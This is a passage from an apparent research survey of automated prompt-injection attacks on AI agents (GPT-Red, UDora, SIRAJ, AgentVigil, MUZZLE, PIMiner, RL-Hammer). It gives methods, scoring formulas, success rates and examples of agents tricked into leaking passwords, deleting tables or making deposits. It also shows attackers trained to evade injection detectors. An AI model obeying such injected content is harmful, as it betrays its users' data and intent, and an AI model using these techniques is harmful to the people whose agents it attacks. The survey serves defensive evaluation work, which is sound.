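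OpenAI usually fixes in advance where GPT-Red's attack appears. GPT-Red cannot modify privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of a genuine tool response. An attack that breaks these rules earns zero reward in training. OpenAI considers its checks for invalid attacks highly effective, but it bases this on a qualitative review, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

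Other kinds of attack need other rules. OpenAI rejects "jailbreaks" in which the user pastes in dangerous material and asks for a translation, because the user learns nothing new from the reply. When GPT-Red replaces an image in a document, the new image must preserve the facts the user's task depends on. Otherwise, the target could not finish the task even if it ignored the attack.

A valid attack can differ only slightly from cheating. To attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red sent it a message with made-up metadata that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. This is fair because a customer could type the same words, but changing the chat system's own record of who sent the message would be cheating. What counts as cheating also depends on who the attacker is supposed to be. Chen and colleagues let DTap's attacker tamper with tool descriptions,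 which makes sense if agents install tools that strangers have published, but would be cheating in a test of what a stranger can do by email.

### The model, its harness or the whole product

Suppose a hostile email leads the assistant's model to write a call that would forward the tax documents. Whether that same call counts as a successful attack depends on how much of the system is being tested. In a test of the model alone, the attack has succeeded. In a test of the model in its harness, the attack fails if the harness lets the mail tool send only to known contacts. In a test of the whole product, the user might see a request for confirmation and decline it.

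Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes several protections around Gemini, including classifiers that look for hostile content, the removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation. A good result for a product like this may come entirely from a filter, and an attacker who gets past it could face a weak model. If the model is tested without such protections, a bad result may overstate the danger to users. In one OpenAI exercise without system-level defences, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would succeed less often because they would also face those defences.

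Damianakis and Psounis tested three such published defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. They collected injections that had worked against the model Qwen3.6-35B, then replayed each one once per defence with the same model. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again. The defences also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The injections were written without regard to the defences, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better.

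A product's name doesn't always identify the target a test used. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those two Anthropic products, says they are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. A system prompt can also change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. Anthropic found a similar improvement with Mythos 5.1.

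The Opus 5 card also reports separate prompt injection tests for coding, computer use and web browsing. Its evaluations "include safeguards" unless otherwise specified. "Safeguards" may cover safety training as well as filters, because the card contrasts the tested model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on the browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a general test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The tests also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much Anthropic's software contributed.

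### Whether generous conditions exaggerate the danger

AutoPI's attacker knows what the user has asked for, can study each failure and may try hundreds of times. A stranger writing to someone's inbox usually has none of these advantages and risks being caught with every failed email. Critics of threat models that give the attacker so much can therefore argue that the resulting success rates exaggerate the real risk. A company that treated those rates as the real risk might hold back an agent that was safe enough, or spend months defending it against attacks nobody could carry out.

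Damianakis and Psounis largely accept the criticism. They call their threat model "deliberately permissive" and warn that its results don't estimate the risk from real attackers. The results also don't set an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could do, for example by choosing where to inject as well as what to write. They chose a permissive model because it exposes the weaknesses that remain as models improve. Once a model resists most stock attacks, an easy test gives every new version a score near zero and can't show whether anything has changed.

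Giving the attacker generous conditions also makes a low score more informative. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, one stock injection succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and allowing up to 529 attempts per scenario raised that to only 6. This is much more reassuring than a low score from an attacker who sent five emails. A high score is harder to interpret because it may reflect the attacker's privileges more than the target's weakness. One way to check is to repeat the test without those privileges.

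Hofer and colleagues did this in June 2026 using AgentDojo. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of its four worlds, which gave 80 pairs. Their white-box method optimised strings of tokens placed around the attacker's goal, and their black-box method used a language model to rewrite the injection in readable prose. They ran each search four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

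To see how an attacker would do without access to the target, researchers took token strings optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and replayed them on seven other models. This part of the study used 20 pairs and only strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once.

| Model attacked | Success of strings made for one pair | Success of strings made for many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
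| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The strings kept much of their effectiveness within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on GPT-5, which supports the critics on one point. If attackers could practise only on Qwen3-4B, a defender who used the success rate on that model to estimate the risk to a GPT-5 agent would overestimate it by a factor of more than 20.

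Attackers can also practise on GPT-5 itself instead of a small model, because OpenAI sells access to it. When Hofer and colleagues ran their black-box search against GPT-5, about 5% of attempts succeeded, and the best variant of the search succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. Access to the target may not explain the whole difference from the transfer test, because the method changed too. Even on Qwen3-4B, the readable injections did better than the token strings, at 45.2% against 24.1% across all 80 pairs.

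The transfer test covered only token strings optimised on a single model, and Hofer and colleagues note that strings optimised on several models at once might transfer better. There is some evidence that other attacks also transfer poorly. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that they could easily adapt strings they had optimised on Meta's Llama 3.1 to Perplexity's search agent, Sonar. They give examples rather than a success rate, and present the case as a danger of building products on open models. If Sonar was built on a Llama model, this would be another transfer within a model family.

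Hofer and colleagues found that injections written for one particular task succeeded against GPT-5 about as often (4.5%) as injections written to work across many tasks (4.7%). But the general injections never worked on GPT-5 in AgentDojo's travel world, which the search had not included. An attacker may therefore need to know roughly what an agent does, but not what its user has just asked for. If the same holds for AutoPI, telling its attacker the user's task inflates its results less than the critics would suppose.

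The vending-machine test came closer to real conditions. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation of it, but not complete knowledge of the live agent's model and harness. GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation before attacking the live machine, where it achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. A test on one machine can't establish a success rate, and an outside attacker would have had to build the simulation. But the test weakens the argument that failed attempts would give an attacker away, because GPT-Red could make its mistakes in the simulation, where the machine's owners wouldn't see them.

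## Searching for attacks against a given agent

GPT-Red could practice against a simulated vending machine, but practice only helps an attacker that can use a failed attempt to make a better one. Randomly rewording a hostile email works badly against an agent that ignores nearly every attack, because almost every version fails in the same way. Five programs from 2025 and 2026 search more systematically. They differ mainly in how much information they get from a failure, which ranges from the probability of every token to only a yes or no.

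### Why aiming for "Sure" fails on agents

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 program by Zou and colleagues, aimed to make a chatbot begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is", because a chatbot that starts this way tends to go on and answer.

Agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. GCG would push an inbox assistant to open with "Sure", which it is very unlikely to do if it normally begins by restating the user's request. Zhang and colleagues, who developed UDora to address this problem, add that an agent's response style changes with the model, the system prompt and the task, so no hand-written opening suits every agent.

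One of their results supports this explanation. On AgentHarm, the small model Ministral tended to skip the reasoning and go straight to the tool call, even when prompted to reason first. GCG succeeded in 99.4% of cases against Ministral but only 60.8% against Llama 3.1, where it did worse than a stock jailbreak template. The comparison is confounded, however, because Ministral complied with 81.8% of the harmful requests without any attack.

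### How UDora works

UDora leaves the opening of the response alone. It tries to get the name of a chosen tool into the agent's own reasoning, wherever the name would fit most naturally. Suppose the attacker wants the inbox assistant to call the tool that sends mail. Each round has three steps:

1. UDora puts its current string in the email, runs the assistant and records the response, along with the probabilities that the model gave to the possible tokens at each position.
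2. It scores every position in the response for how well the tool's name would fit there, then writes the name over the text at the best positions.
3. It alters the string so that the model becomes more likely to write the name at those positions by itself.

UDora then runs the assistant again with the new string. The assistant's reasoning changes, which shifts the best positions, so UDora repeats the steps until the assistant calls the tool.

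The exact way to score a position would be to calculate how likely the whole name is at that point, but this would take a separate run of the model for every position in the response. UDora makes do with the probabilities it already has from the first step:

*r* = (matched tokens + mean matched probability) / (name length + 1)

Matching starts at the beginning of the name, and a token counts as matched if the response already contains it in the right place. The mean covers the matched tokens and the first unmatched token.

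Suppose a name is three tokens long. At one position, the assistant wrote the name's first token, which had a probability of 0.6, but not its second, which had a probability of 0.2. One token matches and the mean of the two probabilities is 0.4, so *r* = (1 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.35. At another position, no token matches and the name's first token had a probability of 0.3, so *r* = (0 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.075. UDora therefore ranks the first position higher.

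Since the mean can't exceed 1, a position with more matched tokens never scores below one with fewer. The probabilities only affect the ranking of positions with the same number of matches. Zhang and colleagues use a mean because a product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token, which would make the score depend heavily on the length of the name.

UDora can insert the name in several places, as long as the copies don't overlap, and it picks the set of positions with the highest total score. In sequential mode, it works on one new position at a time and moves on once the assistant writes the name there unaided. In joint mode, it works on all the positions at once. A model is more likely to write the name if its earlier text already contains it, so in joint mode a later position could score well only because UDora had inserted an earlier copy. To prevent this, UDora counts a later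 position only if the new string produces a full match at every earlier one.

The third step uses the search method from GCG. UDora calculates gradients to find promising token swaps, tries 128 or 256 altered strings, and keeps the one that gives the name the highest score.

In one recorded attack, the user asked whether a colleague was free one afternoon. The calendar contained a planted request to deposit money at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. At first the agent called the request unrelated and ignored it. After more than ten rounds, the agent reasoned that it should make sure the calendar entry was not a deposit request, and called the deposit tool to check. UDora's strings can look like jumbles of word fragments, so this strange justification seems to have come from the model rather than from the attacker's text.

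### What UDora achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on two models with 8 billion parameters each, both from 2024.

| Benchmark | Model | Stock attack | GCG | UDora, all settings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Llama 3.1 | 57% | 77% | 99% |
| InjecAgent | Ministral | 2% | 50% | 97% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 | 8.5% | 15% | 61.75% |
| WebShop | Ministral | 28.25% | 51.75% | 91.5% |
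| AgentHarm | Llama 3.1 | 80.7% | 60.8% | 97.7% |
| AgentHarm | Ministral | 66.5% | 99.4% | 100% |

The InjecAgent test used 100 cases in which the agent had ignored the attacker's instruction on its own. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the attacker puts the attack string in the title of an unsuitable product to get the agent to select it. One agent looking for laundry bags under $50 selected a set priced at $22,050.21 after stating in its reasoning that the set cost $15.99.

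UDora's combined figures overstate its advantage over GCG, because a case counts as broken if any of eight settings worked (two modes, each with one to four positions), while GCG appears to have had a single run. The best single setting on InjecAgent with Llama 3.1 reached 92%, still well above GCG's 77%. These results come from small 2024 models, so they reveal little about how a current agent would fare.

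Because UDora relies on token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when an interface returns only text.

### SIRAJ: deciding what to test, then rewriting the failures

Testers who run an agent themselves can usually read its trajectory, even if they can't see its probabilities. SIRAJ, which Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Cruz, released in October 2025, requires only the trajectory. It also starts at an earlier step than UDora, the choice of which attacks to try.

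SIRAJ takes the agent's list of tools and a broad risk, such as leaking sensitive information. A language model first lists specific harms the tools could cause, such as leaking a password. It then writes test cases for each harm one at a time, using all its earlier cases for that harm as context. Each new case must lead the agent through a different series of tool calls or change whether the content the agent reads is hostile. A case contains the user's instruction, the contents of the simulated mailbox or website, and the model's prediction of the agent's tool calls.

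Zhou and colleagues tried this on 16 test agents, which they assembled from 12 toolkits containing 123 tools. They chose four risks per agent, six harms per risk and five cases per harm, for a total of 1,920 cases. The 30 cases for each agent and risk included an average of 28.4 different series of tool calls. That average fell to 18.3 when the model could not see its earlier cases, and to 15.6 when it also skipped the list of harms.

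The fixed benchmark Agent-SafetyBench averaged only 5.8, but it has 429 cases, and when Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to the same size, its average fell to 6.6. SIRAJ's advantage over the benchmark therefore comes mostly from its ability to write more cases on demand. Its advantage over simpler ways of generating cases is more impressive. The variety is also partly hypothetical, since only 63.5% of the expected tool-call sequences took place in full in a check on GPT-5-mini agents.

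These first cases state their harmful aim fairly openly, so a careful agent may refuse. SIRAJ hands each refused case to an attacker model, which has up to three attempts to rewrite it. It reads the trajectories of the earlier attempts and chooses from 13 strategies, such as urgency, false authority and technical jargon. Its instructions are to preserve the harm, the intent and the series of tool calls.

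In one example, the agent clicked a link in a phishing email, recognised the fraud and refused to hand over the user's password. It refused again after a rewrite made the email look more official. After the next rewrite, it looked up the password and emailed it to the attacker. However, the rewrites had also changed the user's instruction, which now told the agent to carry out requests without questioning them. An attacker who can only send email couldn't change that instruction. SIRAJ's results for hostile content can therefore reflect reckless user instructions as well as the attacker's skill.

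### Shrinking the attacker

Large reasoning models write better attacks than small ones but are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues used distillation to pass this skill from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) to Qwen3-8B (8 billion), training the small model on the large model's output.

R1's raw reasoning is long and goes in circles, so they made it work through four parts in order: what the test case is trying to do, why the earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use now, and how to apply them. This cut the average training example from 4,976 tokens to 1,479. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 1,950 successful attacks that R1 had made on agents running GPT-5-mini. It then practised on such agents itself, with a reward made up of four terms:

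| What the attacker is rewarded for | Highest value | Weight | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The rewrite stays faithful to the original case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The response marks off its reasoning correctly | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The reasoning has all four parts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Training on this reward only weakly discourages rewrites that change the harm. Half of the faithfulness term depends on keeping the same harm and intent, and the rest depends on keeping the risk category and the tool calls. A rewrite that changes the harm can therefore lose as little as 0.2 out of a possible 2.15, while a success adds 1.

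Zhou and colleagues then ran the trained attacker against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and against the two smaller models again with a system prompt that stressed safety. They measured how often an attacker broke a case that the agent had first refused. Averaged over the five targets, the rates were:

| Attacker | Success within three rewrites |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on R1's unstructured reasoning | 40.2% |
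| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the four-part structure | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the structured reasoning (SIRAJ) | 51.2% |

Qwen3-8B doubled its success rate and caught up with its teacher, R1, while writing about a third as much text per case. Most of the improvement came from imitation, since reinforcement learning added only about 3 points. Imitating R1's finished attacks without the reasoning brought Qwen3-8B to only 36.4%.

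Another ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, measured how much the trajectories help. Against the three models with their default prompts, R1 succeeded 39.2% of the time when it wrote three independent rewrites, 44.9% when it could see its earlier rewrites, and 51.2% when it could also see the trajectories. On agents whose tools had not appeared in training, SIRAJ's small attacker still improved by 18.7 points but did worse than R1.

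The absolute rates call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues ran the target models at their lowest reasoning effort to save money, and some of the cases are debatable. In one, the user asks the agent to email the user's own social security number to a friend, which is unwise but arguably the user's decision. Judging from the published rates, GPT-5-mini agents failed about half of the cases before any rewriting, and requests like this may be part of the reason. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 trajectories.

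### AgentVigil: searching with only a yes or no

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for attacks when the attacker sees no trajectory and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. It borrows the idea from fuzzing, a software testing method in which one program feeds altered inputs to another to see which ones break it.

AgentVigil starts with a collection of attack templates taken from earlier research and websites or devised by people. In each round, it picks a template and has a small language model shorten, expand or rephrase it, write a similar one, or combine it with another. It then tries the new template on a sample of tasks. The template's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where all earlier templates had failed. Combining many yes-or-no results into a graded score lets the search improve templates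 gradually.

AgentVigil also has to choose which template to alter next. It records the templates in a family tree and applies UCB1, a standard rule for dividing attempts between options. The rule adds a bonus to each template's score, and the bonus shrinks as the search makes more attempts with that template and its descendants. AgentVigil can therefore choose a mediocre template it has tried once over a good one it has tried twenty times.

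On AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the target, the benchmark's own hand-written attacks succeeded 38% of the time. The starting collection of templates reached 63% before any search, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%. The templates therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained. The search also depended on good templates, since it stalled after about four rounds when it started from the benchmark's attacks instead.

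The five best templates worked on 65% of tasks that the search had never seen, compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks. They transferred to some other models but not all. On the unseen tasks, they beat the hand-written attacks against GPT-4o-mini (43% vs. 28%) but did worse against GPT-4o (19% vs. 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% vs. 8%). A defender who tested a Claude agent with templates evolved against o3-mini would have underestimated how vulnerable it was.

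### MUZZLE: choosing where on a website to inject

AgentVigil changes only the wording of an attack, while the benchmark fixes the attack's location. On a real website, an attacker also has to choose where to place the attack, such as in a comment, a profile page or a product title. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for agents that operate a web browser. The target agents worked on simulated sites for code hosting, a forum, classified adverts and database administration.

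MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. A language model ranks these parts by how visible they are to the agent, whether an ordinary user could edit them and how much text they hold. MUZZLE also runs the agent with the attacker's goal as its task, which shows the steps the attack will have to spell out.

MUZZLE then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked spot and runs the user's task again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. This lets it try many wordings, with one model query for each, before it runs the full attack. If the attack fails because the agent saw the instruction but ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the instruction. If the agent saw only part of the instruction or none of it, MUZZLE moves to the next spot on the list.

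In a small ablation where the attacker tried to add an unauthorised collaborator to a code repository, both the placement and the wording of the attack mattered. The attack never worked in randomly chosen spots. It also never worked in the title of an issue (a bug report or request that users post on the site), because every version was too long to fit. In the spots that MUZZLE chose, the attack failed with plain or stock wording but succeeded fully in two of five runs with MUZZLE's own wording. On the forum, other activity pushed new posts containing attacks down the page before the agent could read them, but it did see attacks placed in replies to existing posts.

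Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks, which equals the number of successful runs in their results. They made five runs for each combination of goal, model and agent, or 100 in all, so several of the 44 are repeat successes on the same goal. Three of the attacks crossed from one site to another. In two of these, an agent browsing adverts for its user went to the database site and deleted a table. The most reliable attack used a fake login page, presented as a verification step, to capture the user's password in four of five runs with GPT-4o.

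MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for the fixed templates of WASP, an earlier benchmark. But Syros and colleagues chose goals on which MUZZLE had already succeeded, so the true gap is probably smaller. The agents they attacked also had no dedicated defences against injection.

### PIMiner: keeping what worked

Most search programs start over with each new scenario. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Against Agent* that this is why search has lagged behind attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which retain what they learn from thousands of attempts. Their search program, PIMiner, keeps a written record of what it learns.

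Its library consists of text files, one per strategy. Each file records the models and tasks the strategy suits, a general template, some examples and the strategy's known failure conditions. For a new scenario, one language model selects up to three relevant files and another writes the attack, with up to ten attempts. The attacker also receives its history on the current scenario and a summary of what has worked on others in the same batch. After the batch, a third model updates the library by adding examples to existing files, opening a new file for any attack that fits none of them, and narrowing the stated scope of any strategy that keeps failing.

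Wang, Yin and colleagues built the library from 40 training scenarios and four target models, then tested PIMiner on other scenarios and on some models it had never attacked. On 30 AgentDojo scenarios, it succeeded in 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% against GPT-5.1, two models it had not attacked before. It succeeded in only one of the scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5.

The best evidence that the library helps comes from tests without it. When the library and the batch summary were both removed, the average attack success rate on four unfamiliar models fell by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the attacks and by 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library also helped an unrelated attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash using an older search method, which succeeded in 14% of scenarios against GPT-4o-mini without the library and 52% with it.

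A comparison on InjecAgent shows a larger gap but is weaker evidence. PIMiner broke every scenario with GPT-5-nano, while the older search methods TAP and PAIR broke 8% and 1%. The figures for TAP and PAIR come from an earlier paper, and PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its attacks, so a stronger attacker model may explain part of the gap.

### Access, cost and range

| | What the tester must be able to see | Reported cost | Range |
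|---|---|---|---|
| UDora | The whole model, or token probabilities | Up to 500 or 1,000 steps per case, with 128 or 256 strings per step | Malicious users and malicious content |
| SIRAJ | Trajectories | Up to three rewrites per case by a small model, after training | Many harms, for any agent with a list of tools |
| AgentVigil | Success or failure | Ten rounds, with each new template tried on many tasks | Indirect injection, wording only |
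| MUZZLE | Traffic between the agent and its model | About 15 minutes for one successful run | Web agents, both wording and place |
| PIMiner | Trajectories while building the library, then final answers and success or failure | About $20 in queries to the targets for training, then up to ten attempts per scenario | Indirect injection, including against new models |

Fuller access to a model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, black-box search beat GCG, a white-box method. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker sees only whether each injection succeeded, cites this result and adds that white-box attacks won't work for a benchmark that includes proprietary models. Neither point shows whether black-box search would also beat UDora, which outperformed GCG in almost every test that Zhang and colleagues ran. But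 a tester whose agent runs on a commercial model that doesn't provide token probabilities has little use for UDora, except on a stand-in model.

The costs in the table are harder to compare than they look. PIMiner's $20 excludes the cost of the models that write the attacks and maintain the library, because Wang, Yin and colleagues assume that the tester already pays for a Claude subscription. SIRAJ's attacker is cheap to run only because R1 had already attacked thousands of training cases.

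Attack methods also differ in when they do most of their computation. UDora optimises a string for each case, so its total computation grows with every scenario. SIRAJ and PIMiner need more computation at the start and less for each scenario afterwards, which suits a company that retests its agent at every release better than one with a dozen scenarios to check once. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs far more computation at the start. According to Wang, Yin and colleagues, training GPT-Red took computing power comparable to fine-tuning a frontier model.

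The programs also solve different parts of the problem, so a framework could use several together. SIRAJ could turn the inbox assistant's tool list into a varied set of harms to test, and PIMiner's library could supply strategies for the emails. MUZZLE already supports this kind of combination, because Syros and colleagues designed it to accept any black-box method for writing the attack text once it has chosen where the text will go.

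## Training a model to attack by reinforcement learning

PIMiner keeps what it learns in text files, which a model has to read again before each attack. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights. The attacker writes many attacks, a judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attacks like the high-scoring ones more likely.

An attacker that trains against an unchanging target can keep earning rewards with the first trick that works. In self-play, the target trains too, so once it learns to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had a single model alternate between attacker and defender. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to attack its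 Atlas browser agent in 2025. For GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, it trained one attacker and a group of defenders on a far larger scale.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the case of an inbox assistant, one round of training would go like this:

1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation (here, a request to summarise the morning's mail), a set of files and one of the defender models.
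2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives GPT-Red whatever the simulated attacker may know.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is one a real outsider could make. An invalid attack earns nothing.
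5. The program puts the attack in the email and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. It scores both sides. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. It updates the weights of both models.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise earn full marks by refusing to open any mail.

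OpenAI studied this loop in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection. The attacker's success rate rose as it found a strategy, dipped as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. The attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, which exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues studied with probes. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself.

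### Querying the defender in sequence

In the third step, GPT-Red uses a terminal to write its attack to a file and a tool to run the defender on that file. The tool returns the defender's trajectory, the judges' comments and the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

GPT-Red can also write programs to test its attacks. In one task, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red's attack labeled that brand as a database record that didn't belong to the message. It wrote a script that tested five versions of this attack five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time and the fifth only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

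OpenAI tested whether working in sequence helps by giving an untrained attacker the same number of defender queries to use either for independent attempts or one after another, with the earlier results in view. Both success rates rose with more queries, but the sequential attacker did better, especially with many queries. The experiment covered only direct injections against one defender, but it separates the effect of the tool from the effect of training. On indirect injections, GPT-Red used the tool more than GPT-5.5 did and succeeded more often with the same number of queries, so training seems to have taught it to use the tool better.

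### Ordinary tasks as attack environments

OpenAI builds attack environments from its large stock of tasks for teaching models ordinary skills, because writing thousands of hostile scenarios by hand would be slow. It interrupts a tool call during a task and lets GPT-Red edit part of the result, which may be a web page, an email, a calendar entry, the output of a developer's function or a file in a coding project. GPT-Red also has an image generator for attacking agents that look at screenshots or scanned documents. GPT-Red used it to forge a coffee shop receipt that included a web address for sending stolen data.

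The evidence for this choice is indirect. GPT-Red succeeded on scenarios unlike those it had trained on, but OpenAI reports no comparison with an attacker trained on a narrower range of tasks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison with a much smaller attacker. When trained only on AgentDojo's office tasks, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano within ten attempts in 38% of the benchmark's cases. When also trained on coding tasks from AgentDyn, it succeeded in 75%. The added tasks also gave it more training data, so variety may explain only part of the improvement.

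### Why one defender was not enough

The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 ended up using the word "invisible" in most of its questions. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning still tend to settle on a narrow range of similar attacks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods could make attacks varied or effective, but rarely both.

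Rewarding an attacker for variety doesn't make it find new strategies. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, whose attacks a language model judge scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. When they rewarded the attacker for lowering that score, it fell to zero and the attacks still succeeded 98% of the time. But when they read the attacks produced under such rewards, they found the same strategy with superficial changes. Depending on how the reward measured variety, the attacker had changed capital letters and wording, or put an irrelevant question before the same request. Training again from a different random starting point did produce a different strategy, so a tester could get some variety by training several attackers.

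OpenAI had the same trouble in its early runs, where training against a single defender often left the attacker with one narrow class of attacks. It responded by adding defenders. If each defender resists different attacks, the attacker earns more reward by looking for each one's weakness than by repeating the same attack. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight. Many failed, which is good evidence that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. It is weaker evidence that extra defenders prevent narrowing, because OpenAI doesn't measure how varied the attacks were in the single-defender runs.

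*Heads of Security* (2026) gives an example of the same effect. It compares attacks by two RL-Hammer attackers, each trained against a different defence, on only two attack goals. One attacker wrote long, repetitive demands, while the other wrote short messages claiming that the necessary permissions were already in place.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI's main test used scenarios from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection. The company removed the human contestants' attacks, had GPT-Red write new ones, and ran both sets against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the contest. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

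Training explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained to attack, roughly matched the humans with a single untested attack and did much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still. The fairest way to measure what training added is therefore to compare the two models when both can query the defender. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, which may have included GPT-5.1.

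The contest fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so it couldn't reward anyone for thinking of a new place to attack. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

A second test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5. The target was a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini, and the ten scenarios covered kinds of data theft that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker could choose which scenario to try next and apply lessons from one to another. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones, and GPT-Red used fewer tokens. This is the clearest evidence that training improved the attacker, because everything else was the same, though ten scenarios and one small target model are not much to generalise from.

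In both tests, GPT-Red attacked a copy that OpenAI had set up for testing. It met all three of its objectives on the office vending machine, a working system built by the company Andon Labs, whose customers talked to its agent over Slack. GPT-Red had practised on a simulation that closely resembled the real system and let it see the agent's tool calls. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and by July 2026 new safeguards were in testing.

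### What an attacker learns when every attack fails

GPT-Red had the advantage of starting as a frontier model. Other researchers have trained much smaller attackers, which at first may never succeed against a strong target. Four such projects use versions of a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of *K* attacks on the same scenario, each of which earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The training program then gives each attack a weight, called its advantage:

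*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight hostile emails works. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful email gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes the model more likely to write emails like the successful one. But if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about what works.

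If each attack succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

The chance that a group of eight attacks includes at least one success is 7.7% when one attack in a hundred works, but only 0.08% when one in ten thousand does. At the lower rate, an attacker would make thousands of queries and learn almost nothing. The four projects handle this problem differently.

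RL-Hammer trains an attacker on an easy target and a hard one together. An attack that succeeds against only one of them receives part of the reward, so the attacker can start by learning to break the easy target and carry over whatever also works on the hard one. Training on the easy target first and the hard one afterwards failed because the attacker had already specialised. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, compared with 0% to 3% for the benchmark's standard attacks. On AgentDojo, it reached 51% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o completed only 63% of the attacker's tasks even when the user asked for them directly, so 51% is close to the ceiling. Wen and colleagues also rewarded an attacker for fooling a language model that screens for injections. That attacker evaded all four detectors they tried and still succeeded against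 Llama 3.1 97% of the time.

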